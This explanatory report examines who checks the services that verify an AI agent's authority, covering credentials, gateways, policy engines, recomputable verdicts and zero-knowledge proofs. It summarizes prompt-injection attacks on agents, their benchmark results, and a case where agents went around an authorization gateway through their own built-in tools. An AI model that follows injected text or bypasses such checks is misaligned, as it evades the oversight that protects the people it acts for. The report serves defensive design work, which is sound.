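# Trust in Verifiers: Who Checks the Service That Authorizes an AI Agent's Actions

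## What a verification service does and what its users take on trust

A verification service, or verifier, is a party or program that checks a claim about an AI agent or an action it proposes, and returns a verdict of allow, deny, or unable to tell. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organization by calling tools and online services. Some of these tasks involve firms that cannot see the person behind the agent, so they need a way to establish whom the agent works for and what it may do.

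Payment companies and AI developers have already published protocols for transactions by AI agents. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes checking an agent's authority against its organization's own records, names three. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardizes checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. Official guidance is less developed. In mid-2026, NCCoE, the cybersecurity center at the US standards agency NIST, was still soliciting comments on its project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

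Everyone who acts on a verifier's verdicts inherits its mistakes, which raises the question of who checks the verifier.

### One renewal, step by step

A company rents servers from a hosting provider and uses an AI agent to manage the contracts. The agent may renew contracts up to $5,000. When one is about to expire, the agent asks the provider to renew it for a year at $4,200. The provider cannot see what the company has authorized, so it asks an outside verifier whether the agent has the authority to renew. The verifier answers that it does, and the provider renews the contract and bills the company.

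The sequence begins with a delegation, in which a principal (the person or organization the agent acts for, here the company) lets the agent do stated things within stated limits. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific user, and that the user has permitted the action at hand. In their example, a user buying a flight could paste card details into the agent's prompt and ask it to respect a budget, but the budget would then hold only if the model followed that instruction. They would rather have the booking service hold the card and enforce the limit.

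Knowing whom an agent works for does not settle what it may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on. In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, Li and Xia (2026) say a delegation should name its issuer, the agent, the intended audience, the task, the permitted action and resource, the constraints, the period of validity and the conditions for revoking it before it expires. The company's grant of "up to $5,000" gives little of this detail. It should specify, for example, whether $5,000 is the limit for each renewal or for the whole year.

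Next the company turns the grant into a credential. Its identity system records the terms and signs them with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The party that makes and signs a claim is the issuer. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (2026), from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), explains the roles using a university degree. The university issues the credential, the graduate holds it, and an employer's system verifies it before the employer decides whom to hire. In the renewal, the agent is the holder.

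The agent then sends its request, with the credential attached, to the provider. The provider is the relying party, which acts on the verdict and bears the loss if the verdict is wrong. Many descriptions combine this role with the verifier's. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), for instance, lists "Verifier (Relying Party)" as a single role. Combining them works for an employer who checks degrees in-house, but it obscures the difficulty in the renewal, where one organization makes the judgment and another bears the loss.

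*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, keeps the two apart. This Internet Engineering Task Force document sets out an architecture for remote attestation, in which a machine produces evidence about its own state so that others can decide whether to deal with it. It describes two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the agent would first get a result from the verifier, then show it to the provider and perhaps later to other firms. In the background-check model, the provider forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it and waits for the answer. The renewal follows the second model. A passport may be out of date by the time someone looks at it, whereas a background check requires the verifier to be running when the request arrives.

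The verifier then tests the signature, looks up whether the company has revoked the grant, and compares the agent, the provider, the action, the amount and the date with the terms. It also has to check that the pieces belong together. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates a prototype in which authority passes along a chain of agents. The receiving agent rejects individually valid objects if their identities or destinations do not match, and any failed mandatory check stops the operation. A genuine credential attached to another agent's request should therefore fail. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, goes further by trying to bind the agent, the particular request, its context and compliance with the policy into one checkable proof, though he presents this as a hypothesis with a proof of concept.

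A cap on total spending is harder to check because the verifier has to track earlier spending. Two $4,200 renewals would each pass a $5,000 limit if the verifier checked them separately. The protocol in *Provable Authority* reserves the transaction's amount against both the per-transaction and aggregate limits before it issues a single-use credential.

The verifier sends its verdict back to the provider. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation specification, standardizes this exchange between a decision point, which decides whether an action is allowed, and an enforcement point, which lets the action through or blocks it. In the renewal, the verifier is the decision point and the provider's ordering system is the enforcement point. The query names a subject, an action and a resource, and can include context such as the time. The answer is true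 or false, and can include reasons.

That format has no separate value for "unable to tell". When an individual evaluation fails, the decision defaults to false, and may include an error note. Li and Xia instead propose four outcomes: verified for reliance, rejected, uncertain and escalated. Separating rejection from uncertainty helps the provider decide what to do next. It should refuse the order if the company has revoked the grant, but it should probably try again in ten minutes if the verifier's database timed out.

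The provider itself enforces the verifier's answer. Under the specification from Gazitt and colleagues, the provider must stop the request if the answer is "false". If the answer is "true", the provider may renew the contract but does not have to, and it might refuse because the company has not paid its last bill. Birkholz and colleagues likewise have the relying party, here the provider, apply its own policy to the verifier's result. The verifier can make two kinds of error. In a false accept, it allows an action that nobody authorized, and the provider supplies a year of hosting that the company may refuse to pay for. In a false reject, it refuses an action that the company did authorize, so the contract lapses and the company's website may go offline.

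The last step is to record the action. In Li and Xia's design, the company's side and the provider's side each add signed entries about the same action, and neither can overwrite the other's. If the company disputes the bill in March, those entries will be most of the available evidence.

### When a claim needs outside evidence

Li and Xia open their paper with almost this case, an enterprise agent renewing a cloud service, to explain why the company's logs are not enough for the provider. The provider sees an authenticated request and an effect on its own systems. It does not see the employee's original instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether a tool or retrieved text altered the task along the way. The company can hand over a log of all this, but it also controls that log, and the provider is trying to check the company's account.

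They propose a three-condition test for when a claim needs evidence that others can assess independently. First, the claim's validity depends on evidence or authority controlled by more than one administrative domain (roughly, an organization with its own keys, rules and records). Second, somebody must rely on the claim without letting its producer control both the claim and the proof. Third, people must still be able to check or contest the claim after a revocation, a failure or a dispute.

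The renewal meets all three conditions. The company makes the grant, and the provider sets the rules for the account. The provider cannot just take the company's word, and the answer has to remain available even if the company withdraws the grant an hour later or denies having made it. If the company had been renewing a server from its own IT department under its own rules, the claim would have failed the test, and an ordinary internal log would have been enough. Some cases fall in between. For example, whether an auditor who receives part of an execution trace needs outside corroboration depends on the purpose of the audit.

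Hiring an outside verifier is not enough by itself to satisfy Li and Xia's test. The result depends on who controls the issuer, the inputs, the primary record, the policy and the service that reports revocations. A verifier that is a separate organization but reads everything from the company's log is only passing the company's account on to the provider. The test is conceptual, and Li and Xia ran no experiments and had no independent coders apply it, so other analysts might classify borderline cases differently. Their work identifies a need for shared rules of evidence but leaves open whether a central service should supply them.

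### What "verified" can mean

When the verifier reports that the agent's authority is "verified", the provider may think the check established more than it did. Li and Xia distinguish six properties that people tend to conflate when they use the word. A verifier can examine the first five, but it is not competent to judge the sixth, legal effect.

| Property | The question in the renewal | What a "yes" leaves open |
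|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the company's key sign this credential? | Whether the person using the key had the right to |
| Integrity | Is the credential unaltered since the company signed it? | Whether it was complete in the first place |
| Semantic conformance | Do both sides read the fields alike, so that "5,000" means US dollars per renewal? | Whether the grant it describes ever took place |
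| Policy acceptability | Do the verifier's rules accept this agent, for this provider, today? | Whether the rules are sound |
| Evidentiary sufficiency | Is the record, gaps included, strong enough for a $4,200 commitment? | Whether it would do for a larger sum or in a dispute |
| Legal effect | Does the company owe the money? | A matter for the contract, the law or an adjudicator |

A credential can pass the first five checks and still contain a false claim. Suppose a clerk with access to the signing system issues the grant and enters an approval that the finance director never gave. The signature is genuine, nobody has altered the text, the fields are in order, the rules accept it, and the file looks more than adequate for a modest hosting bill. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states in its definition of verifiability that it "does not imply the truth of claims" in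 a credential. Li and Xia call the abuse of this gap evidence laundering, in which a compromised system signs an invented or selective account and the signature makes it look credible.

A sound credential also doesn't show that the agent is competent, and an agent that holds one can still renew the wrong server. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates the identity credential, which establishes who is acting and with what delegated authority, from a profile that would carry a bounded claim about how reliable the agent is.

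### What the provider takes on trust

According to Birkholz and colleagues, a relying party trusts a verifier by securely storing the verifier's public key, or the key of an authority that certifies it, and using the stored key to recognize genuine results. The stored key is a trust root, meaning that the relying party accepts it without further proof and other proofs rest on it. By acting on the verifier's verdict, the relying party also accepts seven assumptions, most of which it cannot test at the time.

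Users of a verification service first trust that its keys are safe. Gazitt and colleagues let a decision point sign its answers so that the recipient can detect tampering by anything between them, such as a proxy. The signature protects the provider only while the verifier alone holds the key. Anyone who steals a copy can sign an "allow" for a renewal that nobody requested, and the provider's software will accept it.

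The verifier's rules also have to be correct and current. If the company cut the agent's limit from $5,000 to $2,000 last week but the verifier still applies the old limit, it can give the wrong answer even though its keys are safe and its software runs as designed. A captured policy authority is worse, because whoever controls the rules can write harmful ones. Li and Xia note that actions allowed by such rules are approved with a valid policy version attached.

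The provider relies on a verdict that depends partly on inputs the provider itself supplies. Gazitt and colleagues state that the decision point must trust the enforcement point to send correct values. Suppose the price has gone up to $420 a month and the provider's ordering system submits the monthly figure. The verifier compares $420 with the $5,000 limit and allows a renewal that costs $5,040 for the year.

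The fourth assumption is that the verifier's code does what its operator claims. For example, the operator may advertise a revocation check on every request while the code treats a failed lookup as "not revoked". Users can't distinguish this from the advertised behaviour until a lookup fails.

The provider also assumes that it can reach the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as one of three ways their passport model can fail. The other two are evidence that fails the verifier's policy and a result that fails the relying party's. If the verifier is down on the night the contract expires, the provider can fail closed and refuse the renewal, or fail open and renew without a verdict. Each choice leaves a different party to bear the consequences. Li and Xia want the parties to agree in advance which outages call for refusal and which permit a time-limited fallback,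 with a note in the record of what was missing and how old any cached data was.

A sixth assumption is that the verifier gives everyone the same answer. It might instead report to the provider that the grant is live and to the company's auditor that the company revoked it on Monday, both in well-formed, signed statements. The security term for this is equivocation, and the provider and auditor would have to compare their statements to discover it.

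Finally, the operator must have no reason to lie. If it collects a fee for every renewal it approves, or belongs to a rival hosting firm that wants this contract to lapse, its interests differ from the provider's, and better cryptography will not change that.

### Who checks the checker

Birkholz and colleagues' basic model assumes that nobody has compromised the verifier since the relying party established its key. For stronger security, the relying party can require the verifier to produce evidence about its own state before accepting any results from it. A cautious provider that required this would have better grounds for believing that no malware had got into the verifier.

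But to judge that evidence, the provider needs someone to supply reference values that describe sound software. It must also trust the hardware that took the measurements, which means relying on the manufacturer's word. If the provider hires an auditor instead, it must assess the auditor's competence and independence, and consider who pays the auditor. Each checker must itself be checked, and this chain can continue indefinitely, return to a party already in it, or stop at something the provider accepts without proof.

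In working systems, the chain of checks ends somewhere. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "roots of trust" for components that somebody must vouch for because nothing generates evidence about them. They also distinguish trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. The provider has to choose whether to trust the roots, and it can choose badly. Li and Xia point out that a compromised root cannot repair itself, so its replacement must arrive through a separately governed channel. They also acknowledge that their design leaves no outside basis for the truth if the owners of the rules and the roots, the issuers, the verifier, the relying party and the adjudicator all collude.

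There are five main answers to where checking should stop and whom to trust at that point. The first is to rely on a single authoritative verifier, isolated and hardened until compromise becomes unlikely. The second is to make verdicts recomputable. In *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a denial is a signed verdict that any party can recompute from the evidence. The third is for a provider to ask several verifiers and act only when a quorum, a set number of them, agrees. The fourth is to keep the verifier but expose its actions, through public records and outside audits, to people who can object. The fifth is to leave the final decision to the party at risk. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the relying party may delegate policy checks to another service but always performs the cryptographic checks itself.

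## One authoritative verifier, isolated and hardened

The simplest approach is to rely on one verifier and make it as hard as possible to compromise. If the company in the hosting example cuts its agent's limit from $5,000 to $2,000, it changes one record, and the next query from any provider is checked against the new limit. If it revokes the grant, there is no second verifier that might keep approving renewals from an outdated record. A single log holds every verdict in order, and when a verdict turns out to be wrong, the company and the provider both know which operator to hold responsible.

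Some limits also depend on one party seeing every query. If two verifiers divided the queries between them, each could approve a $4,200 renewal without noticing that the two renewals together exceeded a yearly cap of $5,000. To enforce the cap, the verifiers would have to share a running total, and whoever kept that total would become the authority on whether the cap had been reached.

### The reference monitor

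The classic statement of this approach is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but no system on the market could keep them apart safely, so it paid for separate machines or cleared every user to the highest level. Anderson identified the main unsolved problem as the malicious user, who has legitimate access and writes programs to get around the controls. Guarding the building and the communication lines doesn't stop such a user.

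Anderson's panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. This component checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. Anderson placed three demands on any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must always be invoked. If the operators suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
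- It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter the mechanism can alter its answers.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson equates the last requirement with being provable. He had little faith in the alternative of hiring "tiger teams" to try to break in. A failed attempt would show only that one team had found no way in, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded.

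A Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system met none of the three demands. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. Even if one counts the operating system itself as the reference monitor, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

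Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes that something else has identified the users, that the premises and communications are secure, and that the hardware works. The monitor's security also depends on the people and tools that build it, since a programmer or a compiler could insert a trapdoor.

### Separating the decision from its enforcement

Zero-trust architecture applies a similar idea to networks. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* focuses on protecting individual resources and does not trust a request more because it comes from inside the organization's network. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the decision point in the NIST model as a policy engine, which grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by configuring the enforcement points.

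This divides the reference monitor's work between an enforcement point and a decision point, and the three requirements apply to them differently. The enforcement point has to sit on every route to the resource, or some requests will escape the check. The decision point contains the logic that most needs complete analysis. Both must resist tampering, as must the connection between them, which did not exist when one mechanism did both jobs. The design inherits the reference monitor's ideas more than its vocabulary. KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* notes that NIST refers to XACML, an access-control standard that already had separate decision and enforcement points.

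The split lets one decision point serve many enforcement points, so a hosting provider, a bank and a domain registrar could all consult the same verifier about the company's agent. It also makes a mistake more serious. According to SecurityWeek, NIST warns that subversion of the policy engine would be damaging, whether by an attacker with valid credentials or accidentally by a legitimate user. NIST therefore wants every configuration change logged and open to audit.

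### A gateway off the agent's host

Recent designs for AI agents put the decision point on a machine that the agent cannot control. Kodathala (2026) observes in *aiAuthZ* that most deployed systems leave authorization to the language model and instruct it to stay within policy. Anyone who can place text in front of the model can then falsely claim authority. Moving the check into separate software on the same host protects less than it seems to, because an attacker who takes over the agent's process also takes over the check.

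Suppose an employee asks the company's agent to renew the server contract. Under aiAuthZ, her software attaches a code to the message. It computes the code from her user name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use random number, using a secret key that she shares with the gateway. The gateway checks that the message is recent (within 300 seconds by default), that the code matches and that the random number is new. It then ties the session to her. Every later tool call must include the identifier of her latest verified message, which expires after a set time. The text "the owner has approved this" on a web page authorizes nothing, because authority comes from the signed message and not from the text that the model reads.

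The gateway next applies the policy. It checks whether the employee's role may use the tool, and refuses any tool the shipped policy does not mention. It also checks the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and applies rate limits. Finally, it adds the decision to an audit log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the database could still rebuild the whole chain, and to detect that, the operator has to periodically store the latest hash elsewhere.

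Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. He ran each attack five times and counted it as attempted if the model made the dangerous call at least once. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool.

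That zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test fixed the caller's role as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners, so the gateway was certain to refuse. Kodathala acknowledges this and says the value lies in getting the same outcome whichever model a company uses. Nine cases from the same study test the identity step better. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments without authenticating the user blocked four. In the five it missed, someone posed as the owner to use a tool that the owner is allowed to use. The rival designs in this comparison were Kodathala's own reduced versions, not the original systems.

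His results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, are less favorable. In its banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but the two models had resisted every attack without it. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut task completion without attacks from 100% to 80% for both models. The gateway blocked both kinds of call using a list of known payees, and any policy engine with that list would have done the same. The identity step did not help because the injected instruction ran under the user's own authority. Similarly, if a poisoned document leads the company's agent to renew the wrong server, the gateway can stop the renewal only if the policy restricts which servers the employee may renew.

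The gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. That figure covers only the gateway's own work, so an agent on another machine would also have to wait for the network.

Always invoking the gateway turned out to be the hardest of Anderson's demands. When Kodathala connected it to two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools and never consulted the gateway. He offers three remedies:

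- a program that scans for overlapping tools
- a network configuration in which the gateway is the agent's only route out
- a credential broker, which keeps passwords and keys on the gateway and releases them only for authorized calls

The broker is the strongest of these, because an agent that goes around the gateway arrives without the credentials it needs.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a company preprint, instead has the tool refuse any action that arrives without a signed decision for exactly that action. In the renewal, the provider's ordering system could do this. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls got through in a test on a single workstation. But he also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, and by his definition any value below 1 means that some actions ran without a valid decision. He attributes the gap to deliberate faults in the test software. The two results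 are hard to reconcile, and someone outside the company would need to repeat the test.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Checking each request separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of requests. For example, an agent with permission to read confidential files and send outside email could use both to leak a file. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the decision point keeps a record of the session and tests each request against what the agent has already done.

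In this design a scope has four parts, S = (R, A, D, X): the resources, the action types and the classes of data that an agent may use, and the pairs of action types that it may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the infrastructure computes the new scope as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate. Any budget the parent has already used also counts against its sub-agent. Muruaga proves from these two rules that the set of resources a compromised agent can reach never grows from one delegation to the next.

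His second theorem concerns combinations of actions. Suppose a leak requires both reading and sending, and the list X prohibits that pair. The decision point refuses whichever action the agent tries second, because the record already contains the first. The proof requires that the list cover every prohibited outcome and stay fixed for the session, and that the decision point take requests one at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents acting at once could each pass the check before the record showed the other's action. The strongest technical reason for a single authority is that a rule about combinations requires one complete and ordered history.

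In tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, the design blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when its list was complete. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. Of the attacks that do harm with a single permitted action, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because the design does not inspect the details of a call, such as which server the agent is renewing.

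In a further test, he assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the malicious call himself after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the leak rate fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain. The success rate of attacks that altered data or bookings fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same types of action as the user's own task. But task completion also fell, by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and 13.9 points without them.

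All of these results depend on Muruaga's assumptions about what the attacker cannot do. The attacker may plant text in the agent's context, take complete control of one agent or tool in the chain, probe for the limits of its permissions, and continue throughout a session. The attacker cannot compromise the decision point, the enforcement point, the evidence store or the key-management system, cannot forge signatures or hashes, and cannot operate across sessions. The last assumption already looks weak, because the only one of Muruaga's 24 attack variants to succeed read a file in one session and sent it in another.

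### Handing over checks on the agent itself

A central verifier can also check attestations, the evidence that an agent or its machine gives about its own state. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension to OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard. The relying party would normally check an attestation itself by verifying the signature, comparing platform measurements with known-good values, and making sure that the statement is fresh and not a replay. The proposal also lets it delegate these checks to an attestation endpoint, which returns a signed answer with the agent's provider, model and version.

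This would suit a small hosting provider that does not want to maintain its own collection of known-good values, but it also concentrates trust. The authorization server that issues the agent's identity token also advertises the addresses of the endpoint and of the keys for checking attestations. A provider that uses both addresses may end up relying on one operator for the claim, its verification and the keys used to confirm that verification. Nagabhushanaradhya requires operators to protect their signing keys and keep the known-good values current, but does not specify how a relying party would confirm that they do.

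### Keys, duties and records

Operators can protect a verifier's signing key by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures without releasing the key. *Provable Authority* describes a suitable arrangement for agents' keys, in which a replaceable long-term key stays inside protected hardware or a key-management service and authorizes short-lived keys for each session. Credentials are tied to the session key, so a thief who copies a credential has only a short time to use it. A verifier could sign its verdicts in the same way. Regular rotation also limits how long a stolen key remains useful, if relying parties stop accepting the old one. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 forged login tokens with a stolen key, which showed Microsoft's customers the need for such precautions.

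Storing the signing key in a hardware module prevents an intruder from copying it but not from misusing it. An intruder who controls the verifier's software can make the module sign a false "allow", and the signature will be genuine. Separation of duties addresses part of this problem. One employee might propose a change to the company's limits and another approve it, while neither can administer the signing hardware or delete the log. An intruder would then need more than one person's access to change the rules and hide the change, although two colluding employees could still do it.

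The choice of signature determines who can check the records later. aiAuthZ uses a secret shared by the user and the gateway, which makes it fast. But Kodathala points out that the gateway could produce a valid code itself, so its records would not convince an adjudicator who distrusts the operator. If the company denied requesting the renewal, the provider could not disprove the denial with these records alone. Where this matters, Kodathala recommends giving each user a private key, although this is somewhat slower and requires more key management.

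### What a proof of the policy engine covers

Anderson wanted certifiers first to prove that a model of the system is secure, then to demonstrate that the working system corresponds to the model. Cedar, an open-source policy language and engine from Amazon, follows almost the same plan. A company could write one Cedar policy that permits its agent to renew contracts up to $5,000, and another that forbids renewals with a supplier the company is suing. The engine takes the policies, the request and data about the parties, and returns "allow" or "deny".

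*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how Cedar's developers wrote a compact, executable model of the engine and proved properties of it with software that checks every step of the reasoning. One property is that the engine allows a request only if some policy permits it and no policy forbids it. Another is that any policy accepted by the validator, a tool that checks policies before use, will not fail because of a type error, such as comparing a price with a name.

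The engine that customers run is a separate program, written in Rust for speed, and the developers did not prove it correct. Instead, they run both the model and the Rust program on many random policies and requests and compare the results. For parts with no counterpart in the model, they run random tests of general properties. The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and the testing exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar. Those 21 bugs are a good reason not to treat a proof about the model as a proof about the product. Random testing makes a remaining discrepancy less likely but cannot rule one out.

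Neither method covers anything outside the engine. If the company types $50,000 when it means $5,000, Cedar will apply the $50,000 limit, and a wrong price from the provider can also lead to a wrong decision. The proofs don't establish that the operator is running the tested version, that its keys are safe, or that the provider's system enforces a "deny".

Cedar still meets a higher standard of verification than the agent designs above. Muruaga states that his two theorems have not been machine-checked, and he relies on ordinary tests to check that his code matches them.

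### The assumption underneath

Critics of the single verifier can cite its own defenders. Kodathala states that a fully compromised gateway host defeats his design, and Muruaga says he does not attempt to prevent such a compromise. Their figures show what a deceived agent can do while the verifier is sound, but do not measure how often verifiers fail. An intruder at the verifier could also do more damage than a deceived agent, which can spend only up to its own limit, because the intruder can approve any purchase by any agent at every provider that consults the verifier. Even without an intruder, an outage would leave all of those providers without verdicts at once.

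The defenders reply that every design has a trusted core. *TrustZero* (2025) concludes that eliminating trust completely is impossible, partly because nobody can fully inspect the inside of some devices. A provider that recomputes a verdict still trusts the evidence and its own software, and one that polls several verifiers trusts whoever chose them. The defenders therefore think it is better to guard one widely known core well than to spread the same trust over many components that receive less attention.

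This reply refutes the claim that some other design needs no trust, but it does not show that a single verifier has the smallest trusted core. Muruaga's reference implementation is 2,500 lines of Python, short enough for one person to read in full. But his trusted base also includes the identity provider, the approval service, the evidence store and the signed policy settings, and nobody has analyzed all of those as completely as Anderson demanded.

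The reply is most convincing when a company uses such a gateway to control its own agents, because the company chooses the operator, can inspect the machine and bears the loss if something goes wrong. The hosting provider also bears a loss, but may have no say in who runs the verifier and no way to inspect it.

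## Verdicts that others can recompute

A provider that cannot inspect the verifier may still be able to check its verdicts. If the verifier publishes its rule and returns each verdict with the signed inputs, or with a proof that the inputs satisfy the rule, the provider can repeat the check. So can the company, an auditor or an expert in a lawsuit. This would make the verifier's signing key much less useful to a thief, who could still sign "allow" for a renewal that nobody requested but could not forge the company's signature on the grant. Anyone who ran the rule on the genuine grant would get "deny" and could show others that the verdict was false.

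When others can recompute a verdict, nobody has to judge the operator's honesty, competence or motives. One careful checker can expose a false verdict even if a thousand others accepted it. People still have to trust a rule, a program or a chip, but many people can examine these, whereas outsiders cannot observe the operator.

The checker can rerun the rule on inputs it can read, verify a mathematical proof about inputs that stay hidden, or accept a chip's signed statement about which program produced the verdict.

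### Running the rule again

The simplest version needs a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Under *Trust Without Trusting*, a 2026 protocol from the Zurich company MolTrust, the company authorizing the agent would write its grant as a file with three blocks. The first lists what the agent may and may not do. The second sets constraints such as amounts and hours, and the third gives the issuer, the agent, the expiry date and an address for checking revocation. Software puts the file into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and the company signs it.

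An evaluator then applies fixed rules. It denies anything the grant does not mention, lets a prohibition override a permission, rejects any onward delegation that widens the grant, and requires an expiry date. It signs the verdict, and anyone with the same inputs and the company's public key can rerun the evaluation and compare the results. A language model would make a poor evaluator because it might give different verdicts on the same request.

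Most of the inputs for checking the $4,200 renewal are in the signed grant and the request, but other limits are harder to recheck. The sample grant in *Trust Without Trusting* allows 20 orders an hour, only between 8:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, and only with parties whose trust score is at least 60. Someone who repeats that check a month later needs the time of the request, the number of orders already placed in that hour, and the score and revocation status at that moment. MolTrust's own registry calculates the scores and reports the revocations, so outsiders who repeat the check still depend on MolTrust for those inputs.

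Recomputable verdicts also depend on the rule itself. The sample grant permits orders by matching a pattern in a web address, so an order for the wrong server would pass if it went to a permitted address and stayed under the spending limit, and everyone who recomputed the verdict would get "allow". Someone also has to recompute the verdict in time. If the provider checks before it renews, it can refuse. If an auditor finds the error in March, the result is useful evidence in a dispute over the bill, but it won't recover an irreversible payment.

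A more ambitious part of the protocol concerns marketplaces and consortia whose operators decide whom to admit. Members may want to know whether the operator follows its own published rules, but a new body appointed to measure compliance would itself need checking. The protocol instead publishes the data and lets anyone compute whether five conditions hold together:

- 31 days have passed since the operator fixed the thresholds, without a qualified objection.
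- A minimum number of relying parties have joined and passed a filter against fake identities.
- They fall into a minimum number of separate clusters, which the software derives from who endorses whom.
- No single party holds more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster holds more than about a third of it.

The production targets are 101 relying parties in four clusters, compared with 11 in three clusters for the demonstration. These conditions measure how widely and evenly a network has adopted the rules. Meeting them does not involve re-examining any particular admission or renewal. The calculation so far runs only on a test network, and MolTrust's registry holds only dozens of agents. In the first phase, only verifiers that have signed a data-processing agreement can repeat the calculation, because the underlying data identifies the parties. A later phase would replace those agreements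 with zero-knowledge proofs.

### Proving that a hidden request satisfies a policy

The company has its own reason to keep its agent's spending limit secret, since a provider that learns the agent is allowed to spend $5,000 has less reason to offer $4,200. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent could use one to prove that a renewal falls within the limit while keeping the limit private.

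Fernández-Fernández and co-author Mar Llambí-Morillas built a proof of concept for this kind of authorization. It works as follows:

1. The policy's author writes it as a circuit, a fixed set of arithmetic constraints. A one-time setup ceremony turns the circuit into a proving key for the agent and a verification key for the gateway, which acts as the verifier.
2. The agent gathers its private data, which consist of a secret *s*, a random number *r*, its authorization attributes *a* and its plan.
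3. The agent's software generates a proof that these data satisfy the constraints.
4. The agent sends the proof with its public identifier, a hash of the plan, a single-use number and the time.
5. The gateway checks the proof, then confirms that nobody has used the number before and that the time falls within the permitted window.

The proof is meant to establish three things at once:

Poseidon(*s*, *r*) = *id*, SHA-256(*plan*) = *h*, and *P*(*a*, *plan*) = 1.

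Poseidon and SHA-256 are hash functions. The first equation ties the proof to the agent's identifier *id*, and the second ties it to the published hash *h* of one plan. The third means the attributes and the plan satisfy the policy *P*. Changing the identifier or the hash should make the proof fail, so a thief could not attach the proof to another agent or plan.

The prototype covers less than the authors' full model. The public statement does not name the policy version, so a checker has to infer it from the verification key. The circuit does not commit to the context of the request, such as the risk level or the state of the session. The gateway, rather than the circuit, handles attempts to reuse a proof. Nothing shows that the agent then carried out the plan it had proved acceptable, which the authors consider an open problem for any proof of this kind.

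On an eight-core desktop computer, the software took an average of 62 milliseconds to prepare the private data, 352 to generate a proof and 309 to verify it. The proof was 805 bytes. Each timing includes starting the program from the command line, so a continuously running service should be faster. These delays hardly matter for one renewal a year, but they would be noticeable for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls an hour. Such an agent could prove a whole plan once instead of each call.

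The circuit's size raises a doubt about the second equation. It has 531 constraints, while a standard circuit for SHA-256 needs tens of thousands, so the prototype probably takes the plan's hash as given instead of calculating it inside the proof. In that case, a valid proof would be tied to a hash without showing that the policy check ran on the plan behind it. Someone would have to examine the code to settle this.

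Another gap is that the published equations do not require an issuer to have signed the attributes. An agent could therefore supply whatever attributes satisfy the policy and produce a valid proof, unless the policy itself requires a signature.

The proof system, Groth16, also depends on the setup ceremony. Anyone who kept the secret random values from the ceremony could forge proofs of false statements that would pass every check. Nobody has independently audited the circuit, which might not express the policy its author intended. According to the paper, a compromised gateway could not make a proof valid for another agent or request. That protects only providers that verify the proof themselves, since the gateway could report "allow" without checking the proof.

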